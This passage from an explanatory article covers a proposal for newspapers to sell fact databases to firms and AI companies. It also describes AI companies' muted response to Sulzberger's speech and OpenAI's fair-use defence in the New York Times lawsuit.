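The newspaper in the bridges example could record each bridge's location, its last inspection date and the document that proves it. A haulage firm or an AI company might pay for updates. Karolian accepts that "you can't own a fact", so the newspaper would have to protect the database with contracts and logins instead of copyright. A customer could still repeat what it learned, so the newspaper would mostly be charging for speed and reliability.

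Sulzberger objected to treating journalism as "data", but Karolian sees a market for it in that form. The two approaches can work together, since someone still has to do the reporting. But a newsroom that sells data records would hire database engineers as well as writers, and would find it harder to argue that AI companies owe it money mainly for its distinctive prose.

### Silence from the AI companies

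No technology leader appears to have publicly called the speech anti-AI, though Sulzberger had predicted that some would. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Perplexity do not appear to have replied directly either. A reply would have brought the speech more attention, and lawyers usually discourage companies from discussing ongoing cases outside court.

OpenAI has answered the accusation of theft in its statements about the lawsuit. In July a spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded to the news organisations' request for sanctions by saying that the Times's case was weakening and that OpenAI would keep defending its users' privacy and "the long-established principles of fair use", according to *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI*, from Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment site.

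OpenAI also maintains *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a page of updates on the case that describes its work with news organisations, including a programme for Ukrainian publishers. On 30 October it added a post titled "Fair use benefits everyone" and pointed to court briefs supporting fair use from authors, journalists, librarians and economists, among others. Sulzberger's fourth step is for publishers to join forces with other creative industries, but some writers and journalists have sided with OpenAI.
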